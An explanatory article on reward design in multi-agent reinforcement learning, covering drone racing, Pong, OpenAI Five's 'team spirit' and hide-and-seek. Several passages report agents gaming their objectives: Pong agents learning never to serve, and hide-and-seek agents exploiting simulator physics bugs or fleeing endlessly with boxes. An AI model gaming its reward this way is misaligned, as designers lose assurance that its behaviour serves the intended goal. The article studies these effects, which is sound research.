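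Engineers have deliberately built the same trade-off into racing cars. *A Non-Cooperative Game Approach to Autonomous Racing* (2017) describes two cars that each choose a path for the next stretch of track. In the basic version, each car is scored on its progress, provided that the cars don't collide. In the "blocking game", a car also gets a bonus for being ahead at the end of the stretch, and the designer sets the size of the bonus. The leading car can then score higher by blocking an overtaking move, even if it makes less progress. The cars plan their moves rather than learn them, so the example is evidence that the bonus rewards blocking, not that reinforcement-learning agents would learn to block.

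The closest evidence for learning agents again comes from drones. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) trained two drones against each other with a reward that depends mostly on who is in front. A drone gets 10 points for passing a gate in the lead and 5 for passing it behind, plus 50 for completing a lap first. It receives small penalties for crashing and rotating fast, but no reward for speed or for getting closer to the next gate.

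The drones flew fast anyway. On two tracks without obstacles, they won 50 of 50 and 42 of 50 simulated races against drones that had trained alone with a reward for progress towards the next gate. But they slowed down once their opponent had crashed. On the more complicated track, a drone averaged 5.9 m/s against an active opponent and 5.3 m/s after a crash, and its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4 m/s. With the opponent out of the race, every remaining bonus for being in front is guaranteed, so flying fast adds risk and very little reward. Similarly, a team in the toy game that is certain to win gains nothing by crossing sooner.

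Pasumarti and colleagues also describe a blocking manoeuvre in a race between real drones. The leader, only slightly ahead, entered a gate on a wide path and forced the other drone to the outside, where it hit the gate's frame. A drone took a safer path when its opponent had already crashed. This behaviour fits the incentive well, but the block is a single manoeuvre. Pasumarti and colleagues do not count how often their drones blocked, or compare that with drones rewarded for progress, so the wide path may not have been a learned tactic.

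Competition can also reward recklessness. In about 64,000 simulated races of four drones, Geles and colleagues found that drones trained alone, with no information about their opponents, finished first most often. They also crashed most often and failed to finish most of their races. If only first place counts, crashing is no worse than coming second, and Geles and colleagues accept that these drones might then be the better choice. Under any scoring that rewards finishing consistently, they prefer the drones that trained against varied opponents.

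### How far to trust the crossroads results

The incentives make all three of Arena's results plausible, but there is little evidence that they happened as described. Song and colleagues do not report how many agents crashed, how long they waited, how often a team posted a blocker or how many times they trained the agents under each reward. In a game with several equilibria, two training runs with the same reward can produce different behaviour. A jam in one run and orderly waiting in another could therefore be due to chance as well as to the change of reward. A significance test would require results from repeated runs.

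Song and colleagues publish learning curves for Crossroads only for the contest between teams. The curves compare five training algorithms by the reward their agents collected and by how they ranked against a stored population of opponents. Song and colleagues describe the reward curves as extremely noisy, because each team's opponents keep changing as they learn. The ranking curves show clear differences between the algorithms. Both kinds of curve support the claim that the agents learned to win, but neither shows whether a team won by blocking or by crossing quickly.

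The size of the teams is also uncertain. According to the description of the experiment, every four agents form a team, but the next sentence refers to "each two agents in the same team". That could mean any pair of teammates, which is consistent with teams of four, or it could mean that a team had two members. The games that Ding lists as ready for training include Crossroads with one or two players per team, but not with four. Team size affects how much a team gives up by blocking, since while one agent blocks, a team of two has half its members out of the race and a team of four has only a quarter.

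It is also unclear how any agent gets across undisturbed when both teams use the tactic. Song and colleagues write that each team learns to block the other's road with one agent, but if both did so at once, both roads would be closed. One team might get its blocker into position first, or the blockers might obstruct only part of the road.

The first reward is called "isolated", but it still depends on what other agents do. In the toy game, for example, a driver who rushes takes 2 s or 8 s depending on the other driver. The first experiment therefore tests selfish agents that affect one another.

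A more serious difficulty is that the second and third experiments differ in several ways. The second has a single group of agents whose reward is a time, while the third has two teams whose reward is 1 or 0 depending on who wins. The blocking could come from the comparison with the rivals, as the toy game assumes, or simply from the division into teams. Song and colleagues write that the blocker lets its teammates cross "undisturbed", which suggests that it also protected them from collisions. If blocking cut a team's own time from 8 s to 7 s, say, a team rewarded only for its own time would also have a reason to block. None of the experiments puts two teams at the junction and rewards each only for its own last arrival. If the blocking disappeared under those conditions, the comparison would be the likely cause.

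No replication of the Crossroads experiments appears to have been published. Arena's toolkit would make one possible in principle, but Song and colleagues have replaced the original training code, and a replicator would have to guess some of the settings. For example, the released two-player version adds a small reward for approaching the target, which is missing from the description of the three experiments. Such a reward gives agents a reason to keep moving forward, so it could encourage rushing in the first experiment and make blocking slightly less worthwhile in the third.

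A useful replication would train agents under each reward from many random seeds and record collisions, every agent's crossing time, and how long agents stand in the rivals' road while their own teammates are crossing. It would also swap agents between training runs to test whether those that learned to wait for one another can still do so with agents they didn't train with.

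## Pong: turning competition into cooperation by changing one number

In *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues varied a single number in the reward for the video game Pong and measured the trained agents' behaviour at each of nine values. In the later Arena junction experiment, the three rewards differed in several ways at once, and Song and colleagues published no measurements of the resulting behaviour.

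In Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen and bat a ball between them. A player who misses the ball concedes a point, and the first to 21 points wins. In the experiment, an agent always received −1 for conceding a point. The reward for scoring, written ρ (rho), ranged from +1 to −1 in steps of 0.25. Setting ρ to 1 gives ordinary Pong, which is zero-sum. When ρ is −1, both agents receive −1 whenever the ball goes out, so both do best by keeping it in play.

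The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates how much discounted reward will follow each possible action if the agent acts as well as it can afterwards. After every step, the algorithm moves its estimate for the action taken towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Each agent had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that computes these estimates from the screen image. Training lasted 12.5 million time steps, divided into 50 epochs of 250,000. Over the first million steps, the proportion of actions chosen at random fell from 100% to 5%, where it stayed for the rest of training.

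### A contest plus a shared loss

If an agent scores *a* points and its opponent scores *b*, the agent's return, ignoring the discount, is ρa − b. The same quantity can be written as

ρa − b = ((1 + ρ)/2)(a − b) − ((1 − ρ)/2)(a + b).

The first term makes the agents compete, because a − b is one agent's lead and the other's deficit. The second is a shared loss, because a + b is the total number of times the ball went out. The two weights add up to 1, so lowering ρ shifts weight from the competitive term to the shared loss.

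For example, suppose an agent wins 21–15 with ρ = 0.5. The contest term adds 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 and the shared loss subtracts 0.25 × 36 = 9, so its return is −4.5. The loser gets −4.5 − 9 = −13.5. Winning is still much better than losing, but both agents would have had a higher return, zero, if they had not played.

According to *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011), every two-player game can be split in this way into the sum of a zero-sum game and a game with identical payoffs, and the split is unique. The zero-sum part gives each player half the difference between its own reward and the other's, and the shared part gives each player half the total. When one agent defects against a cooperator in the Prisoner's Dilemma, their rewards of 5 and 0 split into zero-sum payoffs of 2.5 and −2.5 and a shared payoff of 2.5 each. In terms of Arena's tree, ρ sets the balance between a match-level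 reward and a team-level reward for two agents who are both opponents and teammates.

### What the trained agents did

After training, each pair played ten games with 1% of actions chosen at random. The ± figures show the spread over those games. The agents see every fourth frame of the game, and only those frames are counted.

| ρ | Weight of contest | Paddle bounces per point | Wall bounces per paddle bounce | Frames before serving |
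|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7.15 ± 1.01 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 7.58 ± 0.71 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 6.93 ± 0.49 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 4.49 ± 0.43 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 4.31 ± 0.25 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 5.21 ± 0.36 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 6.20 ± 0.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 0.125 | 409.50 ± 535.24 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 0 | 654.66 ± 542.67 | 0.01 | 393 |

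With ρ = 1, the agents often hit the ball at an angle, so that it bounced off the top or bottom wall. With ρ = −1, they hit it almost horizontally. In some rallies, both paddles moved to the top edge of the screen and passed the ball straight across, potentially forever. The edge made this position stable, since a random action could move a paddle in only one direction and the agent moved it back at the next step.

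The average rally became 66 times as long between ρ = −0.5 and ρ = −0.75. Rally length exaggerates improvements among players who rarely miss, because halving the misses roughly doubles the length, but the miss rate fell just as suddenly. Each point ends with one miss, so the agents missed about 19% of the balls that reached them at ρ = 0, 16% at −0.25, 14% at −0.5 and 0.2% at −0.75.

*How friendly is your AI?*, the same researchers' popular account of the experiment on Robohub, says the transition seems to happen "without abrupt changes". This fairly describes serving time for positive ρ, which rises in steps as the reward for scoring falls, but it doesn't fit their figures for rally length.

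### Why a small change could have a large effect

A simplified rally suggests one explanation for the jump. Suppose an agent can either hit a shot that is certain to score or return the ball flat. If it plays flat, the rally eventually ends with probability *L*, with each agent equally likely to miss. Otherwise, the rally continues forever with no reward or penalty. The winning shot earns ρ, while playing flat earns *L*(ρ − 1)/2 on average.

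At ρ = −0.5, the winning shot gives the agent a reward of −0.5 and playing flat gives −0.75*L*, so flat play is better only if *L* is below 2/3. The pair must therefore be able to keep more than a third of its rallies going forever. That threshold falls to one rally in seven at ρ = −0.75 and rises to 60% at ρ = −0.25. At ρ = 0, flat play never beats a shot that is certain to win.

The agents' skill also depends on how they play, because the ball is easier to return when both hit it flat. Rallies then last longer, which makes flat play even more attractive. Agents that attack never start this cycle, because their rallies end too soon for flat play to benefit them. A small change in ρ could therefore switch a pair between attacking and flat play.

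In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the study, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) similarly note that for any ρ between −1 and 0, the best possible outcome is still an endless rally. But if the agents are too unskilled or the ball is too fast to keep a rally going, an agent may do better by competing for the smaller penalty of ρ instead of −1.

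### The weak middle of the range

Rallies were shortest near the middle of the range. At ρ = 0, halfway between competition and cooperation, they averaged 4.31 bounces, about 40% fewer than in ordinary Pong. The agents neither worked together to keep the ball in play nor sustained long rallies as two strong opponents would.

However, short rallies can come from good attack as well as poor defence. Tampuu and colleagues point out that an agent should still try to score at ρ = 0, because scoring carries no penalty and ends a rally that the agent might otherwise lose. At ρ = 0.25, rallies were almost as short and the agents bounced the ball off the walls more than at any other setting, which suggests attacking play. Matches against outside opponents would help distinguish the two explanations. In the journal version, agents trained on ordinary Pong beat a network trained against the game's built-in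 opponent by 21–2 on average, but the paper reports no such matches for the agents in the middle of the range.

The size of the rewards may also have affected the results. In the 2015 experiment, scoring and conceding each brought a reward or penalty of size 1 when ρ was at either end of its range, but at ρ = 0 only conceding brought one. For the journal version, Tampuu and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that their sizes added up to the same total for every ρ. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change how well a network learns it.

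### Learning not to play

After a point, the ball stays out of play until the agent that scored launches it with a "fire" action. If ρ is 0 or less, an agent's return cannot exceed 0, and an agent that never plays gets 0. In all five of these settings, the agents learned to avoid serving.

The ball still came back into play because some actions were random. In the tests, an agent chose at random 1% of the time, and "fire" was one of four actions, so it served by accident about once in 400 frames. Most of the serving times in the lower half of the table are close to this. In training, with 5% random actions, an accidental serve would have come after about 80 frames. The cooperative agents therefore got to practise rallying because of accidental serves, even though their reward had taught them to avoid serving. If there had been no accidental serves, two agents with ρ = −1 could have earned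 the best possible return without learning to hit the ball.

Above ρ = 0, the incentive is less obvious. Equal players each lose an average of (1 − ρ)/2 per rally, which is 0.25 at ρ = 0.5, yet the agents trained at that value served after 148 frames, far sooner than chance would explain. Tampuu and colleagues suggest that serving can still benefit an agent when the opponent's paddle is badly placed. The agents may also have overestimated their future rewards. In ordinary Pong, both networks predicted rewards of about 0.5 in most situations, although two equal players should expect about 0. Overestimation is a known bias of Q-learning, and Tampuu and colleagues thought more accurate estimates might produce clear cooperation at higher values of ρ.

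A designer who wants long rallies could launch the ball automatically or penalize the agents for every frame they wait. Unlike lowering ρ further, either change would remove the option of waiting without a penalty.

### One trained pair at each setting

The spreads in the table come from ten games between the same two trained networks, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. In a second run, the flat rally might have appeared at −0.5 or failed to appear at −0.75. The spreads at ρ = −0.75 and −1 are about as large as the averages because a few endless rallies can take up most of a game.

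The journal version is a partial check because the agents at ρ = −0.75 had to be retrained with rescaled rewards. Rally length jumped at the same value, although the article's text omits the minus sign. In two of the ten games, the agents never settled into the flat rally. A second run makes a fluke less likely, but two runs are too few to locate the threshold.

Repeated runs are especially important where agents' interests overlap. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (2016) examined simulated learners whose payoffs ranged from opposed to aligned. When the learners had long memories and responded strongly to past rewards, aligned payoffs led them to one of several stable outcomes, and which one they reached could depend on where they started. With opposed payoffs, their strategies could keep changing indefinitely.

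### Does the jump recur?

Some sudden changes in behaviour follow directly from the incentives. The rewards change smoothly as agents give away more, but the best action switches at a single point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation became the better action once each agent gave away more than 40% of its reward. In another example, from *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, the threshold is 25%. In longer games, a policy can be more or less cooperative, so behaviour could change gradually.

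Two later studies of pairs of agents describe gradual effects. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) varies how much weight an agent gives to the other's reward to produce policies with different degrees of cooperation. In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), one agent sends messages to another, and their interests conflict to varying degrees. The agents communicated in proportion to how cooperative the game was, and they could still learn to communicate when their interests partly conflicted. Communication may have faded more smoothly than cooperation did in Pong because a message can be partly informative, while a Pong rally either becomes stable or soon ends.

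The closest parallel to the jump in Pong comes from *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, in which Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven agents in a version of the apple-picking game Harvest. They gradually reduced the share of its reward that each agent kept and divided the rest among the others. Over five training runs, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33% and 540 when they kept 29%. Results also varied much less between runs after the jump, with the standard deviation falling from 171 to 45. In Clean Up, where agents share a river, the total rose more gradually.

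The Harvest threshold depended on how the agents had trained. In the main experiment, they had first learned to strip the trees and continued training from there as the sharing increased. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only trained alone, the group also learned to cooperate when agents kept slightly more of their own rewards than the threshold share, though more slowly. A designer who gradually changes a reward may therefore need to change it more to break an established habit than to prevent it from forming.

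Other studies vary the game's payoffs rather than the degree of sharing. In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024), cooperation drops discontinuously as the temptation to defect increases. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (2024), cooperation first emerges gradually as conditions become more favourable. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds a continuous decline as payoffs increasingly favour defection, but it averages 30 runs at each setting, which can hide jumps in individual runs. If cooperation collapses completely in 10 of the 30 runs at one setting, 15 at the next and 20 at the one after, the average falls smoothly even though no run shows partial cooperation.

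## Dota 2: moving from personal reward to team reward during training

Tampuu and colleagues fixed the balance between competition and shared loss for each Pong run, whereas OpenAI changed the balance between individual and team reward during training. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how the agents in OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2, began by working mostly for their own reward and ended by sharing all rewards equally.

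In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Heroes grow stronger with the gold and experience they earn by killing weak computer-controlled creatures that march along the lanes. In a match of about 45 minutes, each of OpenAI's heroes made about 20,000 decisions. Copies of a single neural network controlled all five heroes, and each copy received an input identifying its hero. The network trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version and 20% against older ones.

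On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned. All these games used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes. The victories reflect the whole system, including ten months of training on a huge number of processors, so we can't tell from them how much the reward scheme contributed.

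### Personal, team and match rewards

OpenAI's researchers used their knowledge of the game to draw up a list of rewards at the start of the project, and they changed it little afterwards. These are some of the main entries.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero |
| Gaining or losing health | Up to 2 either way | The hero |
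| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |

Killing an enemy hero carries a penalty of 0.6 because the kill brings so much gold and experience that the researchers wanted to reduce its total reward.

Every reward except the one for the match result shrinks by 40% every ten minutes of play. Heroes become much more powerful during a match, so without this correction the learning algorithm would concentrate on the last part, where the rewards are largest. Destroying a barracks has a higher base reward than winning, but after 30 minutes it is worth about 1.3, while a win is still worth 5.

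Berner and colleagues express the discount factor as a horizon, roughly the length of game time over which future rewards count. Lengthening the horizon also gave the match result more weight, even though the reward for a win stayed at 5 in the table. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win ten minutes away is worth only about 0.18 to a hero now. With the 840 seconds that OpenAI Five eventually used, it is worth about 2.4.

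### Team spirit

Let ρ_i be the reward that hero *i* earns from the list, and ρ̄ the average over the five heroes on its team. OpenAI mixed the two:

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

The number τ (tau), which OpenAI called "team spirit", runs from 0 to 1. At 0, each hero receives only its own reward, and at 1, all five heroes on a team receive the team's average reward. OpenAI also subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, which makes the game zero-sum.

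Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1, its four teammates earn nothing, and one enemy loses 1. The team's average is 0.2 and the enemies' average is −0.2, so subtracting the enemies' average adds 0.2 to each reward on the hero's team.

| τ | The hero that earned 1 | Each teammate | Team total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |

The enemy team's total is −2 in every row. Team spirit therefore divides a team's reward among its members without changing the total, and the subtraction makes the two teams compete for reward.

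Raising team spirit (τ) also shifts a hero's preference from gathering gold towards attacking buildings. Early in a match, 500 gold is worth 3 to the hero that collects it, and destroying a second-tier tower is worth 3 to each of the five heroes. At τ = 0, a hero values the two equally, leaving aside the enemies' rewards. At τ = 1, its share of the gold reward falls to 0.6, while the tower is still worth 3 because every hero already received that reward in full.

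If the enemies' reward were not subtracted, both teams could earn more by avoiding each other and gathering gold in peace, much as Pong agents with a shared loss could keep a rally going forever. With the subtraction, if all ten heroes collect 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero. A hero gains from gold only if its team gets more than the enemy does, and it gains equally from keeping gold away from the enemy.

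A zero-sum reward can still lead agents to avoid fighting. *TABX* (2026), a simulator for team battles, rewards all allies for any increase in the difference between their average health and the enemies', adding 1 for a win and subtracting 1 for a loss. The penalty for losing often made agents avoid combat, as the Pong agents avoided serving. The simulator therefore decides unfinished battles by average health and counts an exact tie as a loss for the allies, so they lose if neither team takes damage.

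### The price of sharing

Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted τ = 1, so that each hero would act for the success of the whole team. They started with a lower value because sharing rewards makes credit assignment harder, since a hero is also rewarded for its teammates' kills on the far side of the map. This noise averages out over many games, but more noise takes more games to average out.

A simplified calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose the rewards of the five heroes vary independently and by the same amount, and a hero's action affects only its own reward. Ignore the enemies. A hero's own reward then has a weight of 1 − 0.8τ in what it receives, and each teammate's has a weight of τ/5. The number of samples needed to detect the effect of an action is proportional to the variance of the reward divided by the square of the effect, which is

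1 + 4(τ/5)² / (1 − 0.8τ)²

times the number needed without sharing. This comes to 1.02 at τ = 0.3, 1.11 at 0.5, 1.79 at 0.8 and 5 at 1. On these assumptions, a little sharing costs almost nothing, and the step from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples the data required.

In Dota 2, heroes affect one another's rewards, which is the reason for sharing them. At τ = 0, a hero may earn nothing for protecting a weaker teammate, so it would not learn to do so from its reward, however much data it had. Early in training, however, heroes can hardly fight. Berner and colleagues argue that a clearer personal reward helps them learn the mechanics and tactics of fighting before they learn when to make sacrifices for the team.

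### When OpenAI raised team spirit

In both of OpenAI's long training runs, τ started at 0.3 rather than zero. In the main run, from June 2018 to April 2019, it rose to 1.0. OpenAI then trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, to check whether the final version of its code would reproduce the result. In Rerun, τ stayed at 0.3 until the 13th day, when the researchers raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. Since this run lasted about two months, the change was closer to a switch between two stages than to a gradual increase.

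OpenAI measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system in which an agent that acts at random scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points corresponds to winning about 80% of games. The version that beat OG was rated 254. Rerun had reached 210 when its team spirit began to rise.

The researchers had planned to raise Rerun's reward sharing to 1.0 as well, but it matched the first agent's skill before then, and by the end it won more than 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. Complete sharing was evidently not necessary for play at that level. The result doesn't show that 0.8 is better than 1.0, because the runs differed in many other ways. The first agent's network and the game went through more than twenty major changes during its training, while Rerun trained on the finished version from the start.

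One difference between the runs suggests that sharing rewards can sometimes reduce noise. A hero that dies while carrying a powerful item called Divine Rapier drops it, and any other hero can pick it up. When the item was available in Rerun, the agents steadily lost skill, and they improved again in a repeat without it. The main run did not have this problem. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item made rewards more variable, and that the agent in the main run coped because OpenAI had introduced the item only after τ reached 1. At that setting, a hero's reward is the same whichever teammate profits from the item, so a transfer within the team cancels out. The simplified calculation leaves out this effect because it treats the heroes' rewards as independent.

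OpenAI's researchers chose these schedules by hand, whereas DeepMind used an evolutionary process to choose the personal rewards of its agents for capture the flag. OpenAI's researchers also briefly tried picking one of four values of τ at random for each game and telling the agents which it was. They hoped that a mixture of selfish and selfless games would expose the agents to more styles of play, but soon decided that it wasn't helping.

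### How well OpenAI tested it

Berner and colleagues also trained agents at several fixed values of τ and compared how many updates each needed to reach a given rating. Below a rating of 125, agents with τ = 0 learned fastest. Agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those with 0.5 reached 150 and 175 in the fewest updates. The simplified calculation predicts almost no difference between 0 and 0.3, so something else, possibly chance, must explain the early lead at τ = 0.

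These experiments used batches an eighth the size of Rerun's and covered about a week of training. OpenAI had the resources to repeat only the standard setting, with τ = 0.3. Four such runs differed by about 2 rating points, and the researchers used that spread to estimate the uncertainty for the other settings.

The results support starting with little sharing and increasing it as the agents improve, at least up to a team spirit of 0.5. However, they stop at a skill of 175, while OpenAI raised team spirit in Rerun at 210. That 35-point gap is more than four times the difference that gives an 80% chance of winning. Berner and colleagues hypothesized that 1.0 would be best later in training because it rewards what they really care about. Testing this would require a set of long runs that differ only in their schedule, including some that stay at 0.5 throughout, and nobody appears to have published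 such a set at this scale.

### Rewarding only the result

In another small experiment, OpenAI kept only the reward for winning or losing. Team spirit then makes no difference, because teammates always receive the same reward. The researchers also lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour, since otherwise the result would hardly count during most of the match.

To the surprise of Berner and colleagues, agents rewarded only for winning or losing reached a rating of 155, although they needed far more data than agents with the full list of rewards. A hand-written program that could defeat beginners had a rating of about 100, a gap large enough that the trained agents won almost every time. Song and colleagues considered win-or-lose rewards too sparse to learn from alone. This run is a counterexample, although it depended on an amount of computing few researchers have. Judging from the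 games they watched, Berner and colleagues thought these agents played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end. One would expect a reward for the result to work best late in the game, because fewer events come between an action and the outcome.

The full list of rewards does not measure winning exactly. When OpenAI stopped randomising team spirit, the network still contained 128 numbers that had represented its value. Setting them to zero later made the agent win about 55% of games against its unmodified self, although it collected roughly the same reward as before. The learning algorithm had not produced this improvement, probably because it barely affected the reward being maximised.

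Agents that act together don't always cooperate well. At one stage, all five heroes habitually gathered in a single lane and fought anyone who came near. This earned more reward in the short run but gave up the gold in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues don't say what the team spirit was at the time. A higher value might not have broken the habit, since the group was collecting plenty of reward for everyone and the loss came later. To discourage it, the researchers assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from its reward for every second it spent elsewhere. Agents they later trained without the penalty did almost as well, so it may never have been necessary.

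### Later tests, and other ways to set the balance

In an independent test, *Megaverse* (2021), team spirit made no difference or hurt performance in seven of eight three-dimensional tasks. The paper used a fast simulator to train teams of two and four agents with and without team spirit, with three runs per setting, raising τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. In two of these seven tasks, which involved exploring and collecting objects, agents could score well while ignoring one another, so sharing rewards added noise without removing any conflict. In several others, the agents learned too little for any reward scheme to have much visible effect.

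The exception was a task in which agents stack boxes into a tower. A box placed at height *h* earns 2^*h*, so the top is by far the most valuable spot. Four selfish agents did worse than one agent alone because they competed for the reward. Team spirit improved results for both team sizes.

Willis and colleagues found a similar contrast. Gradual sharing helped in Harvest and Clean Up but not in a third game, where agents choose between mushrooms that reward only the eater and mushrooms that reward everyone. Total reward in that game fell slightly. Eating either kind makes more of that kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the shared kind, because the others will then eat it too. Once the agents had learned this, their interests no longer conflicted, so there was no conflict for sharing to remove.

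Their results also suggest that complete sharing may not be best. Converted to OpenAI's scale, the smallest amount of sharing that reliably produced cooperation was about τ = 0.82 in Harvest and 0.88 in Clean Up. New groups trained at these values did better than groups that shared everything. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps a little more of its own reward can more easily tell what its actions achieved, which is also the reasoning behind team spirit. In Clean Up, one agent still cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got all its reward from its share of the others'. However, the advantage over more complete sharing is uncertain. In the gradual runs, Clean Up groups collected 4,613 on average at the threshold and about 4,300 at the next two levels of sharing. With only five runs at each level, that difference could be due to chance.

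Many designers still share rewards fully. *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* (2025) gives every player on a team the reward for a goal, whoever took the shot, and shares its smaller rewards for things such as spacing and formation in the same way. Li and colleagues list designing team incentives among the main challenges of multi-agent learning in video games.

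Other recent work tries to avoid choosing a single weight for mixing individual and team rewards. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) leaves the rewards unchanged and modifies the updates to the agents' networks. The update that would improve an agent's own return may conflict with the one that would improve the group's average return. An earlier method of this kind, Altruistic Gradient Adjustment, modifies the updates so that agents move towards stable solutions for the group and away from unstable ones.

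Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, keep the agents' rewards separate and work out which rewards each action could have influenced. In level-based foraging, they found that agents with fully shared rewards learned to cooperate, but their training signal could become very noisy in large teams. Agents with their own rewards could learn faster but sometimes settled on poor joint behaviour. Their method counts a teammate's reward towards an action only from the first moment when the action could have affected that teammate, either directly or through others. In Dota, for example, a hero in the top lane would get no credit for a kill in the bottom lane a second later, but could get credit for a kill that happened after the hero had had time to walk there.

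Team spirit applies the same τ to every pair of heroes at every moment, while this method adjusts to which agents can affect which others. How much data it saves depends on how closely the agents interact. For five agents that never affect one another, Le and Ta prove an upper limit on the data needed that is a fifth of the limit for ordinary shared reward, the same factor as in the simplified calculation. If every agent can affect all the others within a step, the method saves almost no data. It needs a map of these influences, which Le and Ta either supply or have the program estimate during training. They tested the method on teams with a common goal, so it is unclear how well it would work in a game like Dota, where an action can also affect a teammate by affecting the enemy.

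## Hide-and-seek and capture the flag: what team contests teach

OpenAI's Dota 2 heroes learned from a long list of rewards that researchers had weighted by hand. Two other experiments with team contests used no hand-set weights. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, agents learned almost entirely from whether their team was succeeding at that moment. In DeepMind's Capture the Flag, a process modelled on evolution set how much each game event counted, based on which agents won matches.

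### Hide-and-seek: one reward for the whole team

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in an area with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents can grab, move and lock objects, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. Each game starts with a preparation phase in which the seekers can't move and everyone's reward is zero. After that, every hider gets +1 at each step if the seekers can't see any hider, and −1 if they can see at least one. Every seeker gets the opposite. The only other reward term is a penalty of 10 for going too far outside the play area.

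The whole team therefore loses its reward if one hider is exposed, even if the others are well hidden. The last-arrival reward at the crossroads similarly penalized every driver when one was slow.

The reward doesn't mention boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both. Their strategies changed in six stages.

| Who changed | New behaviour | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From early on |
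| Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | About 25 million |
| Seekers | Use ramps to get over the shelter walls | About 100 million |
| Hiders | Move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | About 110 million |
| Seekers | Climb a locked ramp onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock all the boxes before the seekers can use them | Later still |

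Most of these changes were worthwhile only because of what the other team had just learned. Locking a ramp is a waste of time if the seekers don't know how to climb it. The moving target problem generally makes learning harder for agents, but here it gave each team a series of new problems to solve, which Baker and colleagues call an autocurriculum.

The hiders needed about 10 million episodes to learn to counter the ramps, and the seekers then needed about 270 million to learn to get past that defense by riding boxes. One likely reason for the difference is that the hiders could already move and lock boxes, so they only had to do the same to ramps. To ride a box, a seeker has to bring it to the ramp, climb up, hold on and steer, and it earns nothing until it has done all four.

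### Blocking doors and sharing the work

Much of the hiders' learned behavior obstructed the seekers. They pushed boxes into doorways and locked them, and they kept the seekers from using the ramps. In a variant of the game where hiders had to protect food, they also learned to trap the seekers.

These tactics resemble the blocking at the crossroads, which benefited the blocking team only when the reward compared the two teams. A hider, however, succeeds only when the seekers fail, so any reward for staying hidden gives it a reason to obstruct them, even if the seekers' reward has nothing to do with the hiders'. Obstruction also does less harm to the agent's own team here. Blocking a road delays the blocker's team, whereas locking a ramp during the preparation phase only takes time that the hider could have spent building.

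The hiders also divided the work, often by each fetching a different box for the shelter. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36% more. This is weak evidence of coordination, since three hiders who ignored one another would probably also lock more boxes than one. The shared reward explains why a hider would work on a shelter that its teammates also use.

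Agents reached fewer of the six stages when Baker and colleagues varied the team sizes, box shapes and layouts less from game to game. According to OpenAI's *emergent tool use*, a post by the same researchers, agents learned to lock the ramps when each update of the network used a batch of 32,000 or more samples, but never did so in the allotted episodes with batches of 8,000 or 16,000. Neither comparison varied the reward, so it remains unclear whether hiders with individual rewards would also have built shelters together.

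### Exploiting the physics engine

The researchers write that agents often found unintended ways to exploit the game or its simulated physics. The technology site Packt Hub lists four examples from their post:

- Seekers could ride a box because agents move by applying a force to themselves, and this works even when they are standing on the box they are holding.
- Without a penalty for leaving the play area, some hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly.
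- Hiders exploited the way the simulator handles contact between objects to remove the ramps from the play area altogether.
- Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle and launched themselves into the air.

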